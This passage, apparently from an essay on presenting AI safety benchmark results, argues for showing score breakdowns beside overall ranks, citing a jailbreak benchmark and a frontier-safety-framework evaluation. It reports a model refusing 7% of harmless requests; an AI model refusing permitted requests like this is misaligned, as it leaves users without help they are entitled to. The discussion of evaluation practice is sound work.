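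A publisher can print an overall score beside the profile of separate scores. MLCommons does this in its trial jailbreak benchmark, which reports how much safety a system loses under attack, both for each hazard and overall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also lists companies by total score, then gives full breakdowns. The leader beat the runner-up by 34% to 33%, but the breakdown lets readers see that first place meant very little, since the leader scored lower on identifying risks (26% against 32%) and analyzing them (21% against 28%).

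Many readers won't take that minute, so the summary itself has to be harder to misread. For o3, a publisher could print "first or second of 26 on most reasonable weights; refuses 7% of harmless requests." This is barely longer than a rank and a score, and a buyer who needs a model that refuses less often can see from it that she should look further down the list.
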